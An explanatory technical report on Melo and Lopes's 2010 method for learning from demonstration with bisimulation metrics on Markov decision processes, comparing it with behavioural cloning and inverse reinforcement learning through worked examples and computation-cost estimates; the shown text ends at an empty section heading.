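# Learning from demonstration with MDP-induced metrics: the method of Francisco Melo and Manuel Lopes

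## The problem: learning a whole policy from a few demonstrated actions

Learning from demonstration means learning a behaviour from examples of someone else performing it. In *Learning from Demonstration Using MDP Induced Metrics* (2010), Francisco Melo and Manuel Lopes proposed a way to generalize a few demonstrated actions to all the situations that nobody demonstrated. Their method uses the structure of the decision problem to measure how similar two situations are, and a classifier then applies the expert's actions to similar situations. The paper appeared in the 2010 proceedings of ECML PKDD, a European conference on machine learning and data mining (pages 385–401).

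### States, actions and values

The "MDP" in the title stands for Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential choice. It has five parts: a set of states $X$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $P$, a reward function $r$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. $P_a(x,y)$ is the probability that taking action $a$ in state $x$ leads to state $y$. Taking $a$ in $x$ earns an immediate reward $r(x,a)$, and a reward received $t$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

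A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. Its value in a state is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect when it starts there and follows the rule. At least one policy does as well as or better than every other in all states at once. Any such policy is optimal, and all optimal policies share one value function, $V^*$, which satisfies

$$V^*(x) = \max_{a}\Big[\, r(x,a) + \gamma \sum_{y} P_a(x,y)\, V^*(y) \Big].$$

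The expression inside the brackets has its own name, the action value:

$$Q^*(x,a) = r(x,a) + \gamma \sum_{y} P_a(x,y)\, V^*(y).$$

This is what the agent can expect if it takes $a$ now and acts optimally afterwards. An agent that knows $Q^*$ needs no further planning. As Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, it just picks the action with the highest $Q^*$ in its current state.

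For example, a robot vacuum cleaner might be in the bedroom, in the hall or on its charging dock. From the bedroom it can stay put or roll into the hall. From the hall it can stay, roll back or dock. Every move succeeds, docking gives a reward of 10 and ends the task, every other action gives 0, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Then $V^*$ is 10 in the hall and $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ in the bedroom. In the hall, docking has an action value of 10, staying has 9 and rolling back has 8.1, so the optimal policy is to head for the dock.

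### What the learner has to work with

A planner knows the reward and looks for the policy. In learning from demonstration the learner does not know the reward. It has a demonstration, which is a set of state-action pairs

$$D = \{(x_1,a_1), (x_2,a_2), \dots, (x_n,a_n)\},$$

each giving the expert's action in one state. Melo and Lopes assume that the expert's policy is optimal for some underlying MDP. The learner must produce an action for every state, including the many that do not occur in $D$.

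Problems usually have many states. Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009), in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider it impractical to specify the complete desired policy for a problem with more than a few dozen states. Human time is still the bottleneck, and Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also start from the time people must spend on demonstrations.

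By itself, the optimality assumption tells the learner almost nothing about the undemonstrated states. Melo, Lopes and colleagues had already observed in *A unified framework for imitation-like behaviors* (2007) that if a policy can describe a task, some reward function makes that policy optimal. One such function gives a reward of 1 for the action the policy prescribes and 0 for any other. This construction works for every policy, so however the learner fills in the undemonstrated states, some reward makes both its choices there and the expert's recorded actions optimal. A method therefore needs something more to determine the actions in those states, such as a preference for some rewards over others or an assumption about which states are alike.

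### Copying the actions

Behavioural cloning makes an assumption, often implicit, about which states are similar. It treats the problem as ordinary supervised learning, with states as inputs and the expert's actions as labels. A classifier trained on the pairs in $D$ predicts a label for each new state, without using rewards, planning, or knowledge of what the actions do.

The classifier's action in a new state depends on which demonstrated states it treats as close, and that depends on how the states are described. Suppose the vacuum cleaner's state is its position on a floor plan. Two spots on either side of a thin wall have almost the same coordinates, so a classifier that uses coordinates will tend to give both the same action, though the way to the dock may be left from one and right from the other. Two identical corridors at opposite ends of the building have very different coordinates,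 so a demonstration in one does little to help the classifier in the other. With enough data the classifier will correct both errors, since it can learn where the wall is from the labels, but six demonstrated states are too few for that.

In the survey chapter *Abstraction Levels for Robotic Imitation*, Lopes, Melo and colleagues (2010) make two further complaints about methods of this kind. Their example is a system that learned from demonstration with support-vector machines, a standard type of classifier. They argue that such methods trust the demonstrator too much, and that what the learner picks up is specific to its own context and does not carry over to a different environment. The second complaint is more serious, because a table of actions does not record what the actions were for. If the furniture is moved, the learner has no basis for working out a new route.

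### Inferring the reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the purpose of the demonstrated behaviour, in the form of a reward function that would explain it. The learner then plans with that reward, which gives it an action in every state. This also works when the learner's body or abilities differ from the expert's, because the learner can plan for the same reward with its own actions.

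The version that Lopes, Melo and Montesano used in 2009 is Bayesian. It starts from a model of a slightly unreliable expert, who picks action $a$ in state $x$ with probability

$$L_r(x,a) = \frac{e^{\eta Q^*_r(x,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\eta Q^*_r(x,b)}},$$

where $Q^*_r$ is the optimal action value under a candidate reward $r$, and $\eta$ expresses how far to trust the expert. If $\eta$ is 0 the expert chooses at random; as $\eta$ grows, mistakes become rare. Multiplying these probabilities over all the pairs in $D$ gives the likelihood of the demonstration under $r$. Combined with a prior over rewards, the likelihood tells the learner which rewards are probable.

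Many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, the 2000 paper in which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the first algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning, treats this "degeneracy" as a key issue throughout. If the learner in the vacuum cleaner example sees the expert's choice in both rooms, a reward of 10 for docking explains those choices, but so does a reward of 20, or a penalty of 1 for every step taken off the dock. A reward of zero everywhere also explains them, since every policy is then optimal. Ng and Russell addressed this with a heuristic that prefers rewards that separate the observed policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives, which turns the search into a linear program that a computer can solve efficiently.

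More observation of the same kind does not help. In 2021 Cao, Cohen and Szpruch restated that even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward undetermined. They then studied a variant of the problem that rewards some randomness in the policy. They showed that demonstrations under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward in this variant, but a learner watching one expert in one house has neither kind of demonstration.

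For someone who only wants the policy, the choice between rewards of 10 and 20 for docking is harmless, because both lead to the same behaviour. A partial demonstration creates a worse ambiguity. Suppose the learner sees only that the expert rolls from the bedroom into the hall. One candidate reward gives 10 for docking. Another gives 1 for every step spent waiting in the hall and nothing for docking. Waiting forever is then worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, so the hall has value 10 and the bedroom 9, as they do under the first reward. In the bedroom, staying is worth 8.1 under both rewards and leaving is worth 9. With $\eta = 1$, the expert's move has probability 0.71 under either reward, so the demonstration is equally likely under both. But the machine would go on to its dock under the first reward and wait in the hall until its battery dies under the second.

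The likelihood sensibly penalizes the all-zero reward, which scores 0.5 on the same observation. But it also distinguishes between rewards that one might prefer it to treat alike. Doubling the docking reward to 20 raises the score from 0.71 to 0.86, although the optimal policy stays the same. The inferred reward therefore depends a good deal on the prior and on the scale over which the designer lets rewards vary.

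### The cost of searching through rewards

IRL also required a lot of computation. To score a single candidate reward, the learner needs $Q^*_r$, which it gets by solving an MDP. A common method is value iteration, which starts from any guess at $V^*$, puts it into the right-hand side of the equation for $V^*$, takes the result as the new guess, and repeats until the values stop changing. Each iteration visits every state and every action, and the method needs the transition probabilities. The typical IRL algorithm of the 2000s ran this procedure inside an outer loop that searched over rewards.

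*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng, presents an algorithm that starts with an estimated reward, solves for the best policy under it, compares the result with the expert's behaviour, then revises the estimate and repeats (lecture slides by Ge also cover the algorithm). Gradient methods adjust the reward slightly at each step and must recompute the action values each time.

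Sampling methods need even more computation. Lopes, Melo and Montesano discuss PolicyWalk, an algorithm that moves randomly over a grid of possible rewards and visits the more probable ones more often. For a reward with $M$ free values, the number of samples it needs grows roughly as $M^2$ if the rewards can be scaled to be very small, and roughly as $M^6 e^{2M}$ if they can't. At $M = 20$, these expressions equal 400 and about $10^{25}$. They are growth rates with the constants left out, not running times, but they explain why Lopes and colleagues considered sampling unworkable in large problems.

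### Both routes today

Both routes are still in use. Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models in Robotics*, list behavioural cloning among the most common imitation techniques for large robot models and give Google's RT-1 and RT-2 as examples. Developers of language models also use cloning, which they call supervised fine-tuning, when they train a model to reproduce expert answers.

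Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, compared copying demonstrations with inferring a reward from them, using a small language model. Their IRL method describes each answer by eight features, such as its length and its helpfulness as scored by another model. It fits a classifier to separate expert answers from the model's own, and uses the classifier's score as the reward. A judge model then compared the trained models' answers with the original model's. With 500 demonstrations, copying alone won 57.9% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie, and the inferred reward alone won 64.6%. With 4,000 demonstrations, copying alone won 79.0%, the inferred reward alone won 72.1%, and copying followed by training on the inferred reward won 85.8%.

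That pattern is consistent with a reward making up for missing data. But in the 4,000-demonstration comparison, training directly on the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, without learning a reward from the demonstrations, did as well as using the inferred reward alone (72.4%). Some of the advantage therefore probably comes from knowledge the researchers built into the features.

### How Melo and Lopes came to the problem

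In 2007 Melo, Lopes and two colleagues tried to define what counts as imitation. Biologists had terms for behaviour that only resembles imitation, and the group translated these terms into MDPs. In their account, the distinction depends on whether the learner already knows the reward. If it does, a demonstration only speeds up the discovery of something the learner could have found by trial and error.

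They tested this on a simple recycling game in which a robot clears balls and boxes from a table. Over 200 time steps, a learner without help reached the empty table 34.6% of the time. Learners that started from an optimal demonstration did so between 41.5% and 42.0% of the time, whether the demonstration consisted of states, actions, transitions or transitions with rewards.

A learner that does not know the reward has to build one. If it takes the last state it saw as the goal, two completely different demonstrations with the same ending would teach it the same task. Melo and colleagues classed this as emulation and kept the term "real imitation" for IRL, which uses the whole demonstration. They also insisted that imitation does not reduce to supervised learning.

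The 2009 paper with Luis Montesano stayed with IRL and aimed to reduce the data it needs by letting the learner choose the states in which to ask the expert for an action. The 2010 survey chapter grouped methods by whether a robot copies movements, effects on objects, or inferred goals. The chapter describes an experiment that shows why inferring goals is hard. Children aged three to six watched an adult reach across her body to touch a dot on a table. They touched the dot too, but with whichever hand was easier. When there was no dot, they tended to copy the awkward reach. The adult's movement was the same in both cases, but the children inferred different goals depending on whether there was a dot. Because the same movement can fit different goals, Lopes and colleagues call goal inference an ill-posed problem and favour probabilistic methods that consider several possible goals at once.

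Given that history, the metric paper is a surprising next step. Melo and Lopes treat learning from demonstration as classification, an approach they had found inadequate, and they infer no reward. They use knowledge of what actions do, which plain cloning discards, to define the distance between states.

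## How the structure of an MDP gives a distance between states

The method of Melo and Lopes depends on a distance between states that reflects what actions do. Other researchers had already built such distances to group similar states together and so shrink MDPs that were too large to solve. They started from bisimulation, an exact notion of when two states are the same.

### Bisimulation

Two states are bisimilar if every action has equivalent consequences in both. More exactly, a bisimulation is a division of the states into classes that meets two conditions. For any two states $s$ and $t$ in the same class, every action $a$ and every class $C$,

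$$r(s,a) = r(t,a) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{y \in C} P_a(s,y) = \sum_{y \in C} P_a(t,y).$$

The second condition concerns classes, not individual states. Two identical corridors in different wings of a building can therefore be equivalent even though they lead to different rooms, as long as the rooms are equivalent. Several divisions may meet the conditions (putting each state in its own class always does), and two states are bisimilar if at least one such division puts them in the same class.

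A simple procedure finds the bisimilar states. It begins with all states in one class and splits any class whose members earn different rewards. It then keeps splitting classes whose members have different chances of reaching some other class, until no such classes remain. This takes on the order of $|A||X|^3$ operations, where $|A|$ and $|X|$ are the numbers of actions and states. The idea comes from the theory of concurrent programs, and Givan, Dean and Greig adapted it to MDPs in 2003. Bisimilar states have the same optimal value and the same optimal actions, so a learner could safely copy a demonstrated action from one to another.

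A small difference in transition probabilities can break exact equivalence. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, show this with an MDP of four states and one action, in which only the state $v$ gives a reward. State $s$ leads to $v$ with probability $1-p$, and state $t$ leads to $v$ with probability $1-q$. States $s$ and $t$ are bisimilar only if $p$ and $q$ are exactly equal. With $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.501$ they fall into different classes, just as they would with $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0$. The probabilities in a robot's model usually come from measurements, and those measured separately for two corridors will almost never be exactly equal.

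### From equivalence to distance

Ferns, Panangaden and Precup replaced the yes-or-no answer with a number. They took its form from the equation for $V^*$. Comparing that equation at $s$ and at $t$ gives

$$|V^*(s)-V^*(t)| \le \max_a \Big[\, |r(s,a)-r(t,a)| + \gamma\, \Big|\sum_y \big(P_a(s,y)-P_a(t,y)\big)V^*(y)\Big| \,\Big].$$

The first term compares immediate rewards. The second compares the two distributions of next states, and the metric puts a distance between distributions in its place:

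$$d(s,t) = \max_{a}\Big[\, c_R\,|r(s,a)-r(t,a)| + c_T\, W_d\big(P_a(s,\cdot),P_a(t,\cdot)\big) \Big].$$

Rewards here lie between 0 and 1, and the positive constants $c_R$ and $c_T$ add up to at most 1, so no distance exceeds 1. Ferns and colleagues call $c_T = \gamma$ and $c_R = 1-\gamma$ the natural choice. Doubling $c_R$ doubles every distance, so it only sets the scale. The choice of $c_T$ matters more because it determines how much a difference counts when it appears several steps later.

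$W_d$ is the Kantorovich metric, also known as the Wasserstein or earth mover's distance. In a follow-up on infinite state spaces, Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2005), in *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces*, explain it with a pile of sand and a hole of the same volume. One distribution gives the shape of the pile and the other the shape of the hole. Moving a unit of sand from $y$ to $z$ costs $d(y,z)$, and $W_d$ is the total cost of the cheapest plan:

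$$W_d(P,Q) = \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \sum_{y,z} \lambda(y,z)\, d(y,z), \quad \sum_z \lambda(y,z) = P(y), \quad \sum_y \lambda(y,z) = Q(z),$$

where $\lambda(y,z)$ is the amount that goes from $y$ to $z$. If an action has one certain outcome in each state, $W_d$ is simply the distance between the two outcomes. If $s$ leads to $y$ or $z$ with equal chances and $t$ leads to $y$ or $w$ with equal chances, half the sand is already in place and the cost is $\tfrac12 d(z,w)$.

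Ferns and colleagues proved that $d(s,t)$ is zero exactly when $s$ and $t$ are bisimilar. The distance is also small when the states are nearly bisimilar. Suppose that in the four-state MDP, $s$ and $t$ lead to the same unrewarded state $u$ whenever they do not lead to $v$. Then $d(s,t) = c_T\,|p-q|\,d(u,v)$. For $p = 0.5$, $q = 0.501$ and $c_T = 0.9$, this distance is at most 0.0009.

The 2005 paper gives a general but loose guarantee of this kind. If $c_R$ is 1, $c_T$ is 0.9 and rewards differ by at most 1, distances can be as large as 10. An error of 0.001 in the transition probabilities (measured as the largest error in the probability of any set of next states) then shifts a distance by at most 0.18.

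### Computing the distances

The formula has $d$ on both sides, because the work needed to move sand depends on the distances that the formula defines. The equation for $V^*$ is circular in the same way, and value iteration, which solves that equation, also works here. It starts from $d_0 = 0$ for every pair of states, and $d_n$ is the result after $n$ sweeps over all the pairs.

In the first sweep the transport term is zero, so $d_1$ contains only differences in immediate reward. The second sweep adds differences in the rewards available one step later, and the $n$th sweep adds differences in the rewards available $n-1$ steps later.

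The process converges because each sweep shrinks errors. Suppose two candidate distance functions differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on every pair of states. Any transport plan moves one unit of sand in total, so its costs under the two functions differ by at most $\varepsilon$, and the results after the sweep differ by at most $c_T\,\varepsilon$. There is therefore only one solution, and $d_n$ never exceeds it and falls short by at most $c_T^n$. If the computation stops early, states look closer than they are.

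A small example, invented for this report, illustrates the procedure. It has three ordinary states, $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$, and an absorbing goal $g$, where every action earns 0 and leaves the agent in $g$. In $s_1$ and $s_3$, Left earns 1 and leads to $g$, while Right earns 0 and leaves the agent where it is. In $s_2$, the effects of Left and Right are swapped. Let $c_R = 0.1$ and $c_T = \gamma = 0.9$. All three ordinary states have value 1, because the agent can collect the reward of 1 immediately and earns nothing afterwards.

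| Pair of states | After one sweep | After two or more sweeps |
|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ and $s_3$ | 0 | 0 |
| Any ordinary state and $g$ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| $s_1$ and $s_2$ | 0.1 | 0.19 |

Going Left earns 1 in $s_1$ and 0 in $s_2$, which contributes $0.1 \times 1$ to the distance. Left also moves the agent from $s_1$ to $g$ but keeps it in $s_2$ if it starts there, and $g$ and $s_2$ are 0.1 apart. The total is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$, and Right gives the same result.

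Ferns and Precup (2014), in *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Value Functions*, proved that the metric is the solution of a decision problem about pairs of states. Two copies of the MDP run side by side, one from $s$ and one from $t$, always with the same action in both. The actions are chosen to maximize the discounted sum of the absolute differences between the copies' rewards, while the chance outcomes are linked to minimize it. This sum, scaled by $c_R$, is $d(s,t)$. From $s_1$ and $s_2$, Left earns 1 in the first copy only. The copies are then in $g$ and $s_2$, where Right earns 1 in the second copy only. The total is $1 + 0.9 = 1.9$, and multiplying by $c_R$ gives 0.19 again.

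### When a copied action is safe

The original guarantee of Ferns and colleagues concerns values. If $c_T$ is at least $\gamma$, then

$$c_R\,|V^*(s)-V^*(t)| \le d(s,t).$$

Closeness in value does not justify copying actions, because the states $s_1$ and $s_2$ have identical values but opposite best actions. The learner needs a bound on each action value, which *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning* (Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro, 2021) provides.

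The argument is short. Take the cheapest plan for moving the next states of $s$ under action $a$ onto those of $t$. By the bound on values, a unit that moves from $y$ to $z$ changes value by at most $d(y,z)/c_R$. The expected values of the next states therefore differ by at most $W_d/c_R$, and

$$|Q^*(s,a)-Q^*(t,a)| \le |r(s,a)-r(t,a)| + \frac{\gamma}{c_R} W_d\big(P_a(s,\cdot),P_a(t,\cdot)\big) \le \frac{d(s,t)}{c_R}.$$

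The last step uses $\gamma \le c_T$. So moving from $s$ to $t$ can lower the value of the best action by at most $d(s,t)/c_R$, and can raise the value of any rival by at most the same amount. Call the difference between the values of the best and second-best actions in $s$ its action gap. If

$$\text{action gap in } s > \frac{2\,d(s,t)}{c_R},$$

no rival can catch up, and the best action in $s$ is also the best in $t$.

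When the gap is smaller, the loss from copying is still bounded. An agent that uses the copied action once in $t$ and acts optimally afterwards loses at most $2d(s,t)/c_R$. An agent that copies at every step, always from a state within distance $\delta$, loses at most $2\delta/\big(c_R(1-\gamma)\big)$ in total.

These thresholds are strict. In $s_1$ the best action is worth 1, and staying put is worth 0.9 because it only delays the reward by a step. The gap is 0.1, so the guarantee covers states at a distance below $0.1 \times 0.1 / 2 = 0.005$. That includes $s_3$, at distance zero, but not $s_2$, at 0.19. Excluding $s_2$ is correct, because an agent that kept going Left there would never receive any reward.

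However, the guarantee doesn't cover many states where copying would be fine. For example, suppose we add a third action, Wait, that earns nothing in any state. In $s_1$ it leads to the goal, and in $s_3$ it leaves the agent in place. Left is still the best action in both states, but the formula takes the maximum over all actions, so adding Wait raises $d(s_1,s_3)$ from 0 to $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$, far above the threshold.

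Castro and Precup (2010), in *Using Bisimulation for Policy Transfer in MDPs*, call this tendency "pessimism". They used bisimulation distances to decide which actions to carry over from a small MDP to a larger one, and found that less pessimistic variants of the metric improved the transfer. Pessimism handicaps a learner with few demonstrations because it shrinks the set of states to which the learner can extend each demonstrated action.

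### Matching different actions

The metric also compares actions strictly by name. Left in one state counts as the counterpart of Left in another, even if the second state is a mirror image of the first. In 2008 Taylor, Precup and Panangaden, in *Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms*, relaxed this requirement. Their "lax" metric first compares state-action pairs,

$$\delta\big((s,a),(t,b)\big) = c_R\,|r(s,a)-r(t,b)| + c_T\, W_d\big(P_a(s,\cdot),P_b(t,\cdot)\big),$$

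and then looks for the best match for each action:

$$d(s,t) = \max\Big\{ \max_a \min_b \delta\big((s,a),(t,b)\big),\; \max_b \min_a \delta\big((s,a),(t,b)\big) \Big\}.$$

Two states are close if every action in either one has a close counterpart in the other. In the three-state example, Left in $s_1$ matches Right in $s_2$ exactly, since both earn a reward of 1 and lead to the goal. Likewise, Right in $s_1$ matches Left in $s_2$, since both earn 0 and leave the agent in place. The lax distance between $s_1$ and $s_2$ is therefore zero.

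Taylor and colleagues proved that the lax distance is never larger than the ordinary one and still bounds differences in $V^*$. They tested it on a cross-shaped map with a rewarded centre and four arms of six cells each, where a move succeeds with probability 0.8. No two of the 25 cells are bisimilar, though the arms are copies of each other. When they grouped cells by lax distance, the number of groups fell quickly to six or seven, close to the natural grouping into the centre and six rings. The ordinary metric tended to merge neighbouring cells first, even though these can behave quite differently.

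A demonstration of Left in $s_1$ now applies to $s_2$, but only after the learner translates Left into Right. A learner that copies the label unchanged will choose the wrong action in $s_2$, even though the distance between the two states is zero. With translation, the argument about losses still works. If $b$ is the counterpart in $t$ of the best action in $s$, then taking $b$ once in $t$ and acting optimally afterwards loses at most $2d(s,t)/c_R$.

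Le Lan and colleagues compared the ordinary and lax metrics on 100 randomly generated MDPs with 200 states and five actions. They revealed the optimal values of some states and guessed each remaining value from the nearest revealed state. The lax metric gave the best guesses for $V^*$, but it failed to generalize when they repeated the test with the values of named actions, $Q^*$, as the theory predicts. The ordinary metric generalized for $Q^*$, but less well than a metric that used differences in $Q^*$ directly. That last metric doesn't help in learning from demonstration, because a learner that already knows $Q^*$ doesn't need an expert.

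### What happens without rewards

Both metrics need a reward function that distinguishes between states. If every state and action earns the same reward, the reward term is zero for every pair of states. The transport term is also zero when all distances are zero, so $d = 0$ solves the equation, and it is the only solution because each sweep shrinks errors. A maze and an open field therefore get the same metric, with every state at distance zero from every other, despite their different transition probabilities. Similarly, in the four-state MDP of Ferns and colleagues, setting the reward in $v$ to 0 makes all four states bisimilar, whatever $p$ and $q$ are. All distances are also zero when different actions earn different rewards, as long as each action earns the same reward in every state.

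This is awkward for learning from demonstration, because the learner does not know the reward. Transitions can spread a difference from one state to another, but the first difference has to come from the reward. Computing the metric therefore requires choosing a reward, and the distances depend on that choice. If Left earned 0.5 in $s_3$ instead of 1, it would still be the best action there, but the distance between $s_1$ and $s_3$ would rise from 0 to 0.05, ten times the threshold for safe copying from $s_1$.

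### The cost of the computation

Each sweep requires solving one transport problem for every pair of states and every action. In another example made up for this text, an MDP has 100 states and 4 actions. It has $100 \times 99 / 2 = 4{,}950$ pairs of states, so one sweep of the ordinary metric requires solving 19,800 transport problems. With $c_T = 0.9$, reducing the error to 0.01 takes about 44 sweeps, because $0.9^{44} \approx 0.0097$, or about 870,000 transport problems in total. An error of 0.01 is still twice the safe distance in the three-state example. With $c_T = 0.99$, the same accuracy takes 459 sweeps.

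The lax metric compares every action in one state with every action in the other, so computing it requires solving 16 transport problems per pair of states instead of 4, or 79,200 per sweep.

The transport problems also grow with the number of states. *Methods for Computing State Similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Castro and colleagues, 2006) gives a worst case on the order of $|X|^3 \log |X|$ operations for each problem. Since the number of pairs grows too, doubling the number of states multiplies the worst-case work by more than 32. Value iteration needs far fewer operations, roughly $|A||X|^2$ per sweep.

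Their measurements on the hardware of the time support this. On a grid world with 36 states and 2 actions, the exact computation took 2 seconds at a discount factor of 0.1 and 41 seconds at 0.9. For a coffee-fetching robot with 64 states and 4 actions, it took 58 seconds at 0.1 and 1,024 seconds at 0.9. On a grid world with 100 states, it did not finish at any discount factor they tried, though approximations based on sampling did.

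## From distances to a policy: the 2010 method and its results

In 2004, Ferns and colleagues suggested that their metrics could be used not only to merge states but also to improve methods that estimate a state's value from similar states, such as nearest-neighbour methods. Melo and Lopes used a state metric in much the same way, but to carry over actions instead of values. The abstract of their paper outlines the method and describes the results without numbers. It does not specify the metric, classifier or test problems, or how they dealt with the unknown reward.

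### The steps of the method

The inputs are the structure of the MDP and the demonstration $D$. The first step is to compute the distance $d(x,y)$ between every two states, which requires no demonstrations. The second step turns distances into similarities with a kernel. A common choice is

$$k(x,y) = e^{-d(x,y)/\sigma}.$$

This similarity is 1 for states at distance zero and falls towards 0 as the distance grows. The bandwidth $\sigma$ controls how fast it falls. The similarity is 0.37 at distance $\sigma$ and 0.05 at distance $3\sigma$.

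Next, a classifier learns from the pairs in $D$, with states as inputs and actions as labels. The simplest kernel classifier is a weighted vote. In state $x$, action $a$ receives the share

$$\text{share}(a \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{i:\,a_i = a} k(x,x_i)}{\sum_{i} k(x,x_i)},$$

and the learner takes the action with the largest share. Doing this in every state gives a complete policy. More elaborate kernel classifiers, such as support-vector machines, learn how much weight each demonstrated pair deserves, but they also add up similarities.

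The method uses information about the MDP only through $d$. If $d$ were instead the distance between two points on a floor plan, the same steps would be ordinary behavioural cloning.

### A vote among three states

The three-state example from the discussion of metrics shows how much the choice of distance can matter. The best action is Left in $s_1$ and $s_3$, and Right in $s_2$. Suppose the expert has demonstrated Right in $s_2$ and Left in $s_3$, and the learner must choose an action in $s_1$, which is 1 metre from $s_2$ and 6 metres from $s_3$.

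| Distance | Kernel | Weight of $s_2$ (Right) | Weight of $s_3$ (Left) | Winner in $s_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical: 1 and 6 | $e^{-d}$ | 0.368 | 0.002 | Right, with 99% |
| Bisimulation metric: 0.19 and 0 | $e^{-d/0.05}$ | 0.022 | 1 | Left, with 98% |

The metric leads to the correct action. The physical distance would lead to the wrong action, Right, at any bandwidth, because $s_2$ would still be the closer state.

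This illustration assumes known rewards, which a real learner doesn't have. A practical version must use a stand-in for the true reward, or some other difference between states. If the reward were the same everywhere, every demonstrated pair would have equal weight, so the learner would choose whichever action was demonstrated most often overall, whatever the state, and in this example it would face a tie.

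The learner could instead use a list of candidate rewards, compute the metric for each one, and keep the largest distance for each pair of states. If the true reward is on the list, states that are close under this distance are also close under the true reward, so the guarantee about safe copying still holds. But the learner must compute one metric per candidate, and fewer states will count as close. For example, two corridors may be interchangeable for a robot that has to dock, but not for one that has to clean the kitchen at the end of one of them.

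The bandwidth matters too, because votes add up. It would take 45 demonstrations like the one in $s_2$ to outvote the one in $s_3$ with $\sigma = 0.05$, but only three with $\sigma = 0.2$. A very small bandwidth prevents distant demonstrations from outvoting a closer one, but then the learner relies almost entirely on the nearest demonstrated state.

Adding up votes also reduces the effect of the expert's mistakes. The method assumes an optimal expert, but people make mistakes even when they try to act optimally, as Lopes noted in *Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the slides of a 2011 workshop talk. If there are two actions and the expert picks the wrong one 10% of the time, independently in each state, a learner that copies a single label will also be wrong 10% of the time. With labels from three states at distance zero from one another, the majority will be wrong only 2.8% of the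 time.

### When the closer state has the opposite action

A bisimulation metric can also make the vote pick the wrong action, even when the metric is computed from the true reward. Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner works in a straight corridor with its dock in the middle and at least four cells on each side. It can roll one cell to the left or right. Reaching the dock earns a reward of 1 and ends the task. As before, $c_R = 0.1$ and $c_T = \gamma = 0.9$. The cells to the left of the dock are L1, L2, L3 and so on, and those to the right are R1, R2, R3 and so on, numbered outwards from the dock. The expert has demonstrated Right in L3 and Left in R2. The learner has to choose in L2, where the correct action is Right.

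Ferns and Precup's result implies that each distance here is $c_R$ times the largest discounted reward difference between two copies of the robot that take the same actions.

- From L2 and L3, both copies roll right. The first docks on its second step and the second on its third, so the total is $0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71$ and the distance is 0.171.
- From L2 and R2, two steps to the right dock the first copy but take the second out to R4. The second copy needs four more steps to get back, so its reward is worth only $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$. The total is about 1.49 and the distance is 0.149.

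R2 is therefore closer to L2 than L3 is, although the best action in R2 is the opposite of the best action in L2. With $\sigma = 0.05$, Left gets 61% of the vote in L2, and the robot rolls away from its dock. Floor-plan coordinates would have worked better here. L3 is one cell from L2 and R2 is four cells from it, so with the kernel $e^{-d}$ Right would get 95% of the vote.

This is consistent with the guarantee about safe copying, which for these cells covers only distances below 0.009. Beyond that range, the metric may not rank cells in the order a classifier needs. It was built to bound differences in value, so it counts a delay in reaching the dock as a difference even when the delay doesn't change which action is best.

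The lax metric of Taylor and colleagues would fix this error. L2 and R2 are mirror images, so their lax distance is zero. The learner would translate Left in R2 into Right in L2, and both demonstrations would then favour Right.

An IRL learner could also get this case right, but it would have to assume that the task was to reach a single cell. The two demonstrations would then show that the goal lies between L3 and R2, so it must be L2, L1, the middle cell or R1. Unless L2 is the goal, the best action there is Right, so the learner doesn't have to identify the goal exactly.

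### What Melo and Lopes report

Melo and Lopes report that their method generalizes about as well as IRL-based methods but needs much less computation online. They also report that it generalizes better than other supervised methods that ignore the structure of the MDP.

The advantage over supervised learning is plausible, and the vote among $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ shows one way it can arise. But the metric learner uses a model of what each action does, which an ordinary classifier doesn't have, so the comparison mainly measures the value of that model. The corridor example shows that the advantage doesn't hold for every problem and metric.

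The comparison with IRL is more even, because IRL also needs the transition probabilities to plan. Which method does better should depend on how many rewards the IRL learner considers possible. If the only unknown is the position of a goal, IRL can use a few demonstrations to determine the right action in distant states unlike any the expert has shown, whereas a metric learner needs a demonstrated state that is similar enough. If the reward can take any value in any state, many rewards will fit the demonstration and IRL loses much of this advantage.

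The claim about computation covers only the online computation, which is done after demonstrations arrive. It excludes computing the metric, which can be done beforehand. To estimate roughly how large the excluded part can be, we can use the MDP from the earlier estimate, with 100 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.9, and add 10 demonstrated pairs.

| Work | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
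| Kernel votes in all 100 states, with the distances already known | 1,000 similarities to look up and add |
| Value iteration for one candidate reward, 44 sweeps | 1.8 million multiplications |
| An IRL search that tries 100 rewards | 176 million multiplications |
| Computing the metric, 44 sweeps | 870,000 transport problems |

Once the distances are available, the kernel learner needs very little computation compared with the IRL search. But computing the metric would take 174 million operations, about as many as the entire IRL search, even if solving each transport problem took no more work than reading its two lists of 100 probabilities. Solving one usually takes much more. For a single task with a single batch of demonstrations, the metric method may therefore need more computation in total than IRL.

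Computing the distances in advance is worthwhile if the learner can reuse them many times. It can when demonstrations of one task arrive a few at a time, since new demonstrations don't change the metric. It may not be able to reuse them across tasks. If the metric depends on the reward for docking, a robot needs a new metric to learn to clean the kitchen. The same computation would serve several tasks only if the metric suited all of them.

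### Choosing which states to ask about

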